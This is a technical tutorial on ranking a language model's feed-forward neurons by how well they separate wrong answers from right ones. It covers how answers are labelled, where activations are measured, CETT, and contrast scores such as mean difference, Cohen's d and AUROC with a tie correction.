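# Ranking individual neurons by how well they separate a language model's wrong answers from its right ones

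## What a neuron is, and what it means to rank neurons by errors

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of its arithmetic happens in small units called neurons, and a model has hundreds of thousands or millions of them. Each neuron has a numerical value, called its activation, at every token. Some neurons have higher activations, on average, when the model's answer is wrong than when it is right. Ranking neurons by errors means measuring this difference in average activation for every neuron and sorting the neurons by it.

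Researchers rank neurons this way to catch wrong answers before anyone relies on them, to learn how a model goes wrong, or to reduce its errors by altering a few neurons. The best-known recent case is the "H-neurons". *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that typically fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict whether a model's answer was false. It is harder to tell whether such neurons have anything to do with error itself. Wrong answers tend to come from harder questions, for example, so a neuron that responds to hard questions will look as if it responds to mistakes. In the strict sense, an error-selective neuron is one whose activation differs between wrong and right answers for a reason tied to the error, and most of the difficulty is in showing that the reason is tied to the error.

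### The feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to move information between tokens, then uses a feed-forward network, which many papers call the MLP, to process each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

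*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) takes as its baseline the original feed-forward layer, which multiplies the token's vector *x* by one matrix, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix. Shazeer tried replacing the first step with a product of two different projections of *x*, a design called "gated". With the same number of parameters and amount of computation, the gated versions were somewhat better at filling in missing text: the SwiGLU variant reached a log-perplexity of 1.636, against 1.677 for the original (lower is better). Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Engineers chose this kind of neuron because it lowered the loss, so there was never a guarantee that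 an individual neuron would mean anything to a human reader.

The gated layer computes

$$z = \mathrm{act}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad h = W_{\text{down}}\,z$$

Here $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are matrices that each turn *x* into a longer vector, act is a smooth function that works on each entry separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $W_{\text{down}}$ turns the result back into a vector the length of *x*, and *h* is what the layer adds to the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of *z*, and its activation at a token is the value of that entry.

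The same neuron has a description in terms of weights. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give each neuron two input vectors, which are its rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and one output vector, its column in $W_{\text{down}}$. The input vectors fix how large the activation is for a given *x*. The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. (They also note that most neurons mix several concepts.)

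In SwiGLU, act(*u*) is *u* times the sigmoid of *u*, which rises from 0 to 1 as *u* increases. Suppose that at some token a neuron's gate row gives 2 and its up row gives 1.5. Then act(2) is about 1.76, and the activation is 1.76 × 1.5, or about 2.64. If the up row gives −1.5 instead, the activation is about −2.64. If the gate row gives −3 and the up row gives 1.5, act(−3) is about −0.14 and the activation is only about −0.21. Roughly, the gate determines whether the neuron contributes much, and the up row scales that contribution and usually determines its sign.

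Because activations can be negative, "more active" can mean either a higher value or a value farther from zero, and the two readings can rank neurons quite differently. A neuron whose activation is near −2.64 on wrong answers and near zero on right ones clearly separates the two, even though its activation is lower on the wrong answers.

Papers also differ in which number they call the neuron. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 that matter for grammar. They used the entries of $W_{\text{up}}x$ alone, without the gate, because an earlier study had got better results that way. Their neuron 500 of layer 10 has the same position as it does under the definition above, but a different value, so it helps to check which definition each paper uses before comparing published lists. In code, *z* is the input to the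 down-projection, which is where Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) intervene in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, a re-examination of the H-neurons.

### How many neurons there are

For an ordinary model the count is the number of layers times the number of neurons in each.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 348,160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
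| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

The configuration page *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* gives the dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives those of Meta's Llama models. A model has far fewer neurons than parameters, the individual weights that training adjusts. In Gemma 3 4B, each of a neuron's three vectors has 2,560 entries, so each neuron has 7,680 weights and all the neurons together have about 2.7 billion. Neurons also increase more slowly than parameters, because larger models have longer vectors as well as more neurons. The largest Llama model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest but under 15 times as many neurons.

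The simple multiplication holds only for "dense" models, in which every token passes through every neuron. Many of the strongest open models are now mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Eleven of the thirteen open-weight models on a June 2026 leaderboard in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) are of this type. To rank neurons in such a model, a researcher has to count the neurons in every expert and decide how to treat the many neurons that have no activation at a given token because the token never reached them.

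### What a ranking is for

Ranking neurons requires a contrast score, which is any number that measures how differently a neuron behaves on wrong and right answers. The simplest is the neuron's average activation on wrong answers minus its average on right ones. Sorting neurons by this difference, from highest to lowest, puts those more active on wrong answers at the top and those more active on right answers at the bottom. Each row of the list gives one neuron's layer, its position in the layer and its score. Cavus and colleagues, for example, write neuron 4146 of layer 16 as (L16, N4146).

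A neuron's high rank is weak evidence by itself, because some neuron always comes first. If we shuffled the labels "right" and "wrong" at random, the top neuron out of 348,160 might still have a score that looks good.

How much more evidence a ranking needs depends on how it will be used. For **detection**, which means flagging answers that are likely to be wrong, the neurons must predict errors on questions that weren't used to choose them. Why they predict errors matters less, so a neuron that responds to obscure names would work as long as obscure names keep causing mistakes.

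**Localization** is the stronger claim that the model represents something about error in these particular neurons, and that thousands of others would not have done just as well. Good prediction cannot establish this, as the results of Cavus and colleagues show. Using nine neurons of Gemma 3 4B, their classifier scored a randomly chosen wrong answer to a trivia question above a randomly chosen right one 81% of the time. But across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron they had not selected. They argue that researchers should evaluate detection and localization separately, which seems right.

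Rankings can also be used for **intervention**, which means choosing neurons to change in the hope of changing the answers. The only direct evidence for this use comes from changing the neurons, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, prediction shows only correlation. When Cavus and colleagues set the activations of their nine neurons to zero, the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they did the same to random neurons in the same layers. If the nine neurons had been producing the errors, we would have expected accuracy to rise, so a neuron can help predict errors without being a good one to switch off.

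### A running example, and four statistical terms

Suppose a researcher has a model the size of Gemma 3 4B, with 348,160 neurons, and has collected 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, the group sizes Gao and colleagues used. An answer usually runs over several tokens, so the researcher first has to reduce each neuron's activations over the answer to one number. The data then form a table with 2,000 rows, one per answer, and 348,160 columns, one per neuron. With about 174 times as many columns as rows, some columns will match the right and wrong labels by luck.

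The researcher chooses to include equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the split doesn't reflect how often the model errs. Blind guessing is right half the time on such a set. If the model is wrong once in twenty answers in ordinary use, a detector that looks good on the balanced set will raise many false alarms.

For any single neuron in this table, the **null hypothesis** is that its activation has no relation to whether the answer is right. If that is true, any difference between its two averages is due to which answers happened to be in the sample.

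The **p-value** measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the neuron were unrelated to errors. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the observed one. Because the calculation assumes that the neuron is unrelated to errors, a p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that it is unrelated, though people very often read it that way.

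*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once, and that a small p-value doesn't show which assumption failed. One of those assumptions is that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. Picking neurons from the top of a ranking violates that assumption by design, so a top-ranked neuron's p-value doesn't mean what it would if the neuron had been chosen in advance.

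**Effect size** is how large the difference is, whatever its p-value. A convenient unit is the standard deviation, the typical spread of the neuron's activation from one answer to another. Suppose a neuron's average activation is a tenth of a standard deviation higher on wrong answers. If the activations follow a bell curve, a random wrong answer has a higher activation than a random right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This effect is too small to make the neuron useful, however many answers we test, but its p-value shrinks as the number of answers grows. With 100 answers in each group, the p-value is about 0.48. With 1,000 in each, as in the running example, it is about 0.025, which many journals would call significant. With 10,000 in each, it is below one in a hundred billion.

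A **confound** is a property that is related to both errors and the neuron's activation, and so creates a difference between the groups on its own. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 1.0 on any question about an obscure person and 0.2 on any other question, whether or not the model answers correctly. Questions about obscure people are hard, so suppose they make up 700 of the 1,000 wrong answers and only 200 of the 1,000 right ones. The neuron's average activation is then 0.76 on wrong answers and 0.36 on right ones. That gap is about 26 times what chance would typically produce. With a p-value of practically zero and a large effect size, the neuron would land near the top of almost any ranking. Yet it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones among questions about obscure people, or among the other questions.

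A significance test can't catch this, because the two groups of answers really do differ. Collecting another 10,000 answers of the same kind would only make the p-value smaller. Comparing answers that are alike in the suspected property helps, but the researcher has to think of that property first.

The researcher first labels the answers as right or wrong, records one number per neuron for each answer, and scores the neurons, either individually or all together with a classifier. The researcher then estimates the scores that chance alone would produce and uses that estimate to decide how many neurons to keep. The next step is to check for confounds such as difficulty, topic, length and confidence, and to compare wrong answers with similar right ones. The researcher then uses new questions and new subjects to test the neurons that still stand out. Finally, the researcher examines the text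 on which those neurons are most active and runs experiments that change their activations.

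## Labelling the answers and measuring each neuron

To build a table of 2,000 answers by 348,160 neurons, a researcher must decide which answers are wrong, at which tokens to read each neuron, and what number to record. Any of these decisions can change a neuron's rank.

### Deciding which answers are wrong

Researchers usually start from questions that come with short reference answers, such as those in the trivia collection TriviaQA. The model answers each question, and an automatic procedure compares its answer with the reference.

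String matching takes the least effort. Cavus and colleagues ignore capital letters and punctuation, then count an answer as right if it contains the reference. Anyone can reproduce this, but it makes obvious mistakes, such as counting "John F. Kennedy" as wrong when the only reference is "JFK", or "Paris, not Lyon" as right when the reference is "Lyon".

Another common choice is ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. The researcher labels an answer wrong if its score is below a chosen threshold. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list earlier papers that set the threshold at 0.3 and others that set it at 0.5, so the same answer could be labelled right in one paper and wrong in another. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared the 0.3 rule with human judgments of 200 answers. The answers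 the rule labelled wrong usually were wrong, but it missed many other wrong answers, and a language model acting as judge caught far more. The 200 answers were deliberately chosen to balance cases on which the two methods disagreed, so they are better evidence about which method to prefer than about how often either one fails.

Researchers now usually use a language model to label answers as right or wrong. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three human experts on 97% of 200 answers. That is about the highest agreement one can expect, and it depends on what the judge's instructions count as an error.

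Valjakka and colleagues show how much a judge's instructions affect its labels. Suppose the reference is "Hartford" and the model answers "Hartford, on the Connecticut River". The addition is true, but the reference doesn't support it. A judge looking for unsupported claims will call the answer a hallucination, while a judge looking for false claims will not. Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers from three models for false claims, and a second person independently label 300 of them. The two agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.808 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Every automatic method agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two people agreed with each other. For most combinations of judge and model, agreement improved when the judge was prompted to look for false claims instead of unsupported ones.

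Refusals need a rule of their own, because "I don't know" is neither a right answer nor a false statement. Researchers have handled it in incompatible ways:

- Gao and colleagues require wrong answers to be actual answers, so refusals do not count as wrong.
- Cavus and colleagues count explicit refusals as incorrect.
- Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drop refusals from the data, on the grounds that they are easy to classify as incorrect.
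- In *CHORD* (2026) the judge first sorts answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, and only afterwards are there two labels.

Counting refusals as wrong can put refusal neurons into the ranking. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 whenever the model declines to answer and 0 otherwise, and 150 of the 1,000 "wrong" answers are refusals. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gives a higher activation than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A useless neuron has an AUROC of 0.5. This one has an AUROC of 0.15 + 0.85/2, or 0.575, which is far above what chance would produce with 1,000 answers in each group, even though its activation is 0 on every false answer and every true one. Labelling answers as right, wrong or refused takes almost no extra work and lets the researcher see whether the ranking changes without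 the refusals.

### Asking each question ten times

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. From a single wrong answer, a researcher can't tell whether the model consistently gets the question wrong or did so this time by chance.

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept a question only if all ten were right or all ten were wrong, which left 1,000 examples of each kind. Cavus and colleagues used the same sampling settings and also dropped every question with between one and nine right answers. But they counted refusals as incorrect, so they would label a question wrong if the model declined to answer it all ten times, whereas Gao and colleagues would have excluded it.

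The filter is strict about questions the model answers inconsistently. If each sample has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. A question with a 50% chance passes about once in 500 attempts. Even so, 3,115 of 3,500 questions (89%) passed in *Pipeline, evaluation, and the measurement contract*, an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B. The sampling settings probably raise the pass rate. Both teams restricted each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so a token with a probability of 92% gets picked every time.

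The replication's author points out that this selection favours confident, well-formed responses. It also confounds error with difficulty, because every wrong answer comes from a question the model never got right. Gao and colleagues tested their classifier on only one answer per question. This test includes questions the model gets right only some of the time and is closer to ordinary use.

Sampling ten times also helps keep random labelling mistakes out of the final groups. If a judge mislabels 3% of right answers at random, a question with ten right answers will fail the filter about a quarter of the time, but the judge will almost never mark all ten wrong. The researcher loses some questions, but almost none end up in the wrong group. The filter doesn't catch systematic mistakes. If the reference list lacks a valid name for the right answer, string matching will reject that name all ten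 times, and the question will pass the filter as a consistent error.

### What label errors cost

If the mislabelled answers are otherwise typical, their effect is easy to work out. Let *a* be the share of the "wrong" group that is really right, and *b* the share of the "right" group that is really wrong. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two true groups. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) calls this model mutually contaminated distributions.

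Call the neuron's true AUROC *A*, and draw one answer from each labelled group:

- With probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), both labels are correct, and the answer labelled wrong has the higher activation with probability *A*.
- With probability *ab*, both labels are incorrect, and that probability becomes 1 − *A*.
- Otherwise both answers really belong to the same group, and the probability is one half.

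Adding these up gives the AUROC that the researcher will see:

$$A_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)\,(A - 0.5)$$

With 10% of each group mislabelled, a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.20, or 0.66. The difference between a neuron's average activations on right and wrong answers also shrinks to 80% of its true value.

Label errors of this kind don't change the order of the true scores, because the factor is the same for every neuron. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the related result that one can maximise a classifier's AUROC without knowing how many labels are corrupted. But the errors make the differences smaller, and so harder to tell from chance. When both error rates are 10%, detecting a weak neuron takes about 1.56 times as many answers (1/0.8²), so 1,000 answers per group are about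 as useful as 640 correctly labelled ones.

*a* is easy to underestimate because it is a share of the labelled group, not the judge's error rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 answers, and a judge labels both right and wrong answers correctly 97% of the time. On average, the judge will flag 48.5 of the wrong answers and 28.5 of the 950 right ones as wrong. So 37% of the "wrong" group is really right, which lowers a true AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.63. Drawing equal numbers from the two groups afterwards doesn't fix this, because the "wrong" group already contains the mislabelled answers. The same judge produces a cleaner "wrong" group on harder questions, because the model errs more often on them.

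The formula fails when the mislabelled answers are *not* typical, and the labelling errors can then reverse a neuron's score rather than just shrink it. Valjakka and colleagues found that many labelling methods err mostly in one direction. Methods that require support from the reference tend to mark right answers as wrong when they add true detail. Imagine that 100 of the 1,000 answers labelled wrong are right answers with such detail, and that a neuron has activation 1 on exactly those answers and 0 on all others. With correct labels its AUROC is about 0.45, so it is slightly more active on right answers. With the faulty labels its AUROC is 0.55, which puts it on the other side of the ranking. More data labelled the same way would make this mistake look more certain.

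The remedy is to check 100 answers from each labelled group by hand. This gives rough values of *a* and *b* and also shows whether the mislabelled answers have something in common, which can't be worked out from the formula.

### Which tokens to measure

The choice of token limits what a researcher can learn from a ranking. Orgad and colleagues give the example response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A researcher could measure each neuron at the end of the question, at "Hartford", at the last word, or over the whole response.

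The **last prompt token** comes before the model has produced anything, so a neuron that separates the groups there can be used to flag a likely error before the user sees any of the answer. *HALP* explores this use. Its probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal values, had AUROCs between 0.456 and 0.863 at this stage, depending on the subject area. But a transformer processes text in one direction, so activations at this token cannot depend on the answer that follows. If the model answers the same question ten times, the activation is identical each time, however many of the answers are right. It can therefore show only how likely the model is to get the question right. Orgad and colleagues note that this position misses cases in which sampled answers to one question differ in correctness.

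The **answer tokens** are the ones that state the answer, here "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues define them as the tokens whose alteration would change whether the response is correct, and in practice they had a language model find them. They then trained probes at several positions in two models. These probes used a layer's whole vector rather than individual neurons, with the following AUROCs:

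| Token measured | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The answer token did best every time, though for Llama on trivia the gain over the last generated token was only 0.02. An individual neuron need not follow the same pattern as the whole vector, but Gao and colleagues, who had GPT-4o mark the answer tokens, also note in their code's documentation that training on those tokens predicted errors better than training on the whole output. Marking the tokens loses some questions, 118 of 3,115 in the Gemma replication.

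The model computes the activation at "Hartford" with that word as input, so it has already chosen the word. If the answer is one token long, nothing measured there can have caused it. If the answer is several tokens long, activations at the first token can affect only the later ones. Orgad and colleagues found that the last answer token worked better for detecting errors than the first, and better than the token just before the answer. This suggests using the answer tokens to detect an error after it happens, and the token just before the answer to look for its cause.

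An **average over the whole response** doesn't require marking the answer tokens, but it shrinks the measured difference between wrong and right responses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 higher on the answer tokens of wrong responses than on those of right ones, and the same elsewhere. If the answer takes up 2 of 20 tokens, the average differs by only 0.1. In a 40-token response it would differ by 0.05, so the measurement also depends on response length.

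Gao and colleagues record two averages for each neuron, one over the answer tokens and one over all the other tokens. They use the second to identify neurons that are active throughout the text and to give their classifier extra negative examples.

The two averages can also cause confusion about how many neurons were measured. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons but is sometimes described as having about 917,000 "features", probably because each neuron contributes two columns, one per average (2 × 458,752 = 917,504). Gao and colleagues instead enter the two averages as separate rows, which keeps one column per neuron. This affects claims about sparsity, because 100 selected columns are 0.11 per thousand of the larger count and 0.22 per thousand of the smaller one.

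### Activation or contribution

The simplest measure of neuron *j* is its activation, $z_j$. Gao and colleagues object that a neuron with a high activation can still barely affect its layer's output if its output vector is short. They therefore record CETT, a measure of the neuron's contribution to that output.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced the name CETT in *ReLU² Wins*, where they wanted to make models faster by skipping neurons that contribute little. It stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and describes the whole set of neurons whose outputs are shorter than some threshold. It is the length of the sum of those outputs divided by the length of the layer's full output. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of 0.2, and performance on standard tests fell by about 1%.

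Gao and colleagues apply the ratio to one neuron at a time. Write $w_j$ for the neuron's output vector and double bars for the length of a vector. Setting all the other activations to zero leaves $z_j w_j$, whose length is $|z_j|$ times the length of $w_j$. So

$$h = \sum_j z_j w_j, \qquad \mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert z_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \frac{|z_j|\,\lVert w_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

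hprobes' *How It Works*, the documentation of a software package for finding H-neurons, gives the same formula. It also shows why the calculation is cheap: the lengths of the output vectors are fixed, so the software computes them once.

The vertical bars around $z_j$ remove its sign. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on every wrong answer and −2 on every right one. Its activation separates the groups perfectly, but its CETT is the same for both if the layer's output has the same length throughout. Removing the sign can also help separate the groups. If a neuron's activation is 0 on every right answer, and is 2 on half the wrong answers and −2 on the other half, its average activation is 0 in both groups, but its CETT separates them perfectly.

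Some researchers use CETT to mean a different quantity, $z_j \lVert w_j \rVert$, which keeps the sign and omits the division. A small example shows how much the versions can differ. Two neurons belong to a layer whose output has length 10 on every answer. Neuron A's output vector has length 0.2 and neuron B's has length 0.9. Each neuron's activation is constant within a group of answers.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
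|---|---|---|
| Activation on wrong answers | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Activation on right answers | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Difference in activation | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Difference in CETT, as Gao and colleagues define it | +0.020 | +0.054 |
| Difference in the signed version | +0.20 | −0.54 |

Raw activation places A near the top of the list and B near the bottom, where the neurons more active on right answers are. The CETT of Gao and colleagues shows both as more active on wrong answers and ranks B above A. The signed version gives both differences the same signs as raw activation does, but B's difference is larger than A's.

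The length of $w_j$ is the same for every answer, so multiplying by it does not change the order of the answers for any one neuron. Ranking neurons by AUROC therefore gives the same result for the signed version as for raw activation. Ranking by difference in averages gives a different result, which tends to favour later layers because neuron outputs get longer with depth, as Zhang and colleagues found.

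Dividing by the layer's output offsets that tendency but creates another problem, because the length of *h* varies from answer to answer. If a layer's output is 10% shorter on wrong answers, the CETT of every neuron in that layer will be about 11% higher on them, even if the neurons' activations are the same size. Thousands of neurons could then look mildly error-selective because of one property of the layer. Comparing the length of *h* between right and wrong answers is a quick way to check for this.

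A neuron's CETT can exceed 1 because neurons' outputs can cancel. It therefore isn't quite a share, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the fraction of the information flow that comes from one neuron. If two neurons' outputs point in opposite directions with lengths 3 and 2, and no other neuron is active, the layer's output has length 1 and their CETTs are 3 and 2.

Raw signed activation is the safer default for a ranking of which neurons are *more active* on wrong answers, with CETT as a second measurement. The researcher has to compute both while the model is running, because they cannot recover an average of absolute values from an average of signed ones. Each set of averages takes about 2.8 gigabytes for 2,000 answers and 348,160 neurons at four bytes per number, so there is little reason to save only one.

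## Scoring one neuron at a time: mean difference, AUROC and mutual information

A contrast score turns one column of the table, 2,000 activations and their labels, into a single number. Researchers use several such scores, and these can order the same neurons quite differently. Four invented neurons show why. Each has one activation for each of 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers:

| Neuron | On wrong answers | On right answers |
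|---|---|---|
| Loud | mean 21, standard deviation 10 | mean 20, standard deviation 10 |
| Steady | mean 0.30, standard deviation 0.20 | mean 0.20, standard deviation 0.20 |
| Spread | mean 0, standard deviation 0.40 | mean 0, standard deviation 0.20 |
| Rare | 2.0 on 50 answers, 0 on the other 950 | 0 on every answer |

The activations of the loud, steady and spread neurons follow bell curves within each group.

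### The difference in means

The difference in means, $m_1$ on wrong answers minus $m_0$ on right ones, takes the least computation of the three scores. A program can keep two running totals per neuron while the model generates its answers, without storing the full table. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons by the size of this difference because it needs no trained classifier.

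*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) points out that some neurons have high activations whatever the input, which is the reason for subtracting. Subtraction removes a neuron's usual level but not its scale. The loud neuron ranks first, with a difference of 1.00, even though its activation typically varies by 10 from one answer to the next and its values in the two groups overlap almost completely. The steady and rare neurons tie at 0.10, and the spread neuron gets 0.

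*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an example of this in a model trained on physics data. The feature with the largest difference in mean activation was active on many inputs and didn't pick out the events of interest. A different feature, active on about 14% of inputs, separated those events from the others with an AUROC of 0.913.

Some researchers multiply the difference by the length of the neuron's output vector, as the signed version of CETT does. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) does this too, but before averaging it subtracts the neuron's gate value (the gate row's result before the smooth function) from its activation, because this gave the best detector on two of its three models. Most of the neurons it selected were in the upper layers. These layers may hold more information about errors, but multiplying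 by the output length favours them whether or not they do.

### Dividing by the spread

The standardised difference, usually called Cohen's *d*, measures the gap between the means in units of the neuron's own standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_0^2}{2}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations on wrong and right answers. This form of *s* is for groups of equal size; otherwise the larger group gets more weight. The loud neuron's score falls to 0.10, the steady neuron's rises to 0.50, and the rare neuron's is 0.32.

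For two groups of *n* answers each, the formula in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) for the standard error of *d* reduces to

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 + d^2}{4n}}$$

For the steady neuron this is about 0.045, so the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.59. Like a p-value, the interval is reliable only for a neuron chosen in advance.

Welch's *t* divides the same gap by the standard error of the gap, which shrinks as the number of answers grows:

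$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers. With *n* answers in each group, *t* equals *d* times the square root of *n*/2. In the running example that factor is about 22.4 for every neuron, so *t* and *d* produce the same ranking. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) computed both scores for 98,304 neurons and ranked the neurons by the size of *d* to find those that distinguish literary prose from AI-written prose.

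Student's *t* and Welch's *t* differ when the groups are unequal in both size and spread. Suppose there are 100 wrong answers and 1,900 right ones, and a neuron's standard deviation is twice as large on the wrong ones. Student's *t*, which assumes equal spread, would be about 1.8 times as large as it should be. Welch's *t* avoids this error by estimating each group's spread separately.

Both scores need only one more running total per group, the sum of squared activations. A program should keep these totals in high precision, because for a neuron like the loud one the variance is a fairly small difference between two large numbers.

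Extreme values can distort *d*. If a single wrong answer gave the steady neuron an activation of 50, the difference in means would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, but the standard deviation would rise far more, and *d* would fall from 0.50 to about 0.13. That one answer in 2,000 would drop the steady neuron from first place to second, behind the rare neuron and barely ahead of the loud one. The spread neuron has a *d* of 0 because its means are equal.

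### AUROC

AUROC uses only the order of the activations. Sort all 2,000 from lowest to highest, number them 1 to 2,000, and give tied values the average of their positions. If $R_1$ is the sum of the positions of the wrong answers, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{R_1 - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

The numerator is the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic. It counts the pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose two wrong answers have activations 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones have 0.4 and 0.1. The wrong answers have positions 4 and 2.5, so *U* is 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. Dividing by the four pairs gives an AUROC of 0.875.

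For bell curves with equal spread, AUROC follows directly from *d*. Subtract a random right answer's activation from a random wrong answer's. The result also follows a bell curve, with mean *ds* and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the probability that it is positive is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The steady neuron, with a *d* of 0.5, therefore has an AUROC of 0.64, and the loud neuron has 0.53. The formula fails for other shapes. It would give the rare neuron 0.59, when the real figure is 0.525.

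A single wrong answer out of 1,000 can change the AUROC by at most 0.001, however extreme its activation. Computing the AUROC takes more computation and memory than computing means, because the program has to store and sort each neuron's activations. Sorting 2,000 numbers takes roughly 22,000 comparisons, so all 348,160 neurons take about 8 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the neuron is more active on right answers, and a neuron with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the groups as well as one with 0.8. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) searched for neurons that respond to the tens digit in addition problems and listed those with an AUROC of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of wrong answers to medical questions, ranks neurons by the larger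 of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. This score doesn't show whether a neuron is more active on right or wrong answers. It also raises the average for a useless neuron in the running example from 0.50 to about 0.51, because chance differences in either direction now increase the score.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies protein models with gated neurons, instead flips the AUROC only if the neuron's activations are mostly negative. The score then measures whether the neuron's activation moves farther from zero in its usual direction. For ranking neurons that are *more active* on wrong answers, the plain signed AUROC is easier to interpret.

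AUROC misses the spread neuron. Its activation on a random wrong answer is higher than on a random right one exactly half the time, so its score is 0.5. If the researcher ranks the absolute values instead, the same neuron has an AUROC of 0.70. This is one good reason to record CETT as well as the signed activation.

### Ties and rarely active neurons

The rare neuron has an AUROC of 0.525, slightly below the loud neuron's 0.528, but all 50 answers on which it is active are wrong. If 50 answers were picked at random from the 2,000, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a quadrillion.

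The two facts fit together once we look at the standard error. When activation has no relation to correctness and there are no ties, *U* has a variance of $n_1 n_0 (N+1)/12$, where *N* is the total number of answers. Ties reduce it. If $t_k$ is the number of answers sharing the *k*-th tied value, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(U) = \frac{n_1 n_0}{12}\left[(N+1) - \sum_k \frac{t_k^3 - t_k}{N(N-1)}\right]$$

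For the rare neuron, 1,950 answers share the value 0, so the bracket shrinks from 2,001 to about 146 and the standard error of the AUROC falls from 0.0129 to 0.0035. Dividing the excess of 0.025 by the standard error gives a *z* of about 7.2 with the correction and 1.9 without it. A *z* of 1.9 is unremarkable even for a single neuron chosen in advance, while a *z* of 7.2 would occur by chance about once in a trillion tries.

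So software that omits the correction will rank neurons like this too low. Sorting by AUROC alone has the same effect, because the correction changes *z* but leaves the AUROC at 0.525.

The tie correction may also have no effect in a SwiGLU model, because activations are seldom exactly 0. An inactive neuron usually has a small value such as 0.003 or −0.01. These values break the ties at random, and *z* returns to roughly 1.9. A researcher can recover the lost evidence by rounding activations whose magnitude is below a small threshold to 0 before ranking. Exact ties also occur in mixtures of experts if the researcher records 0 for every token that never reached the neuron.

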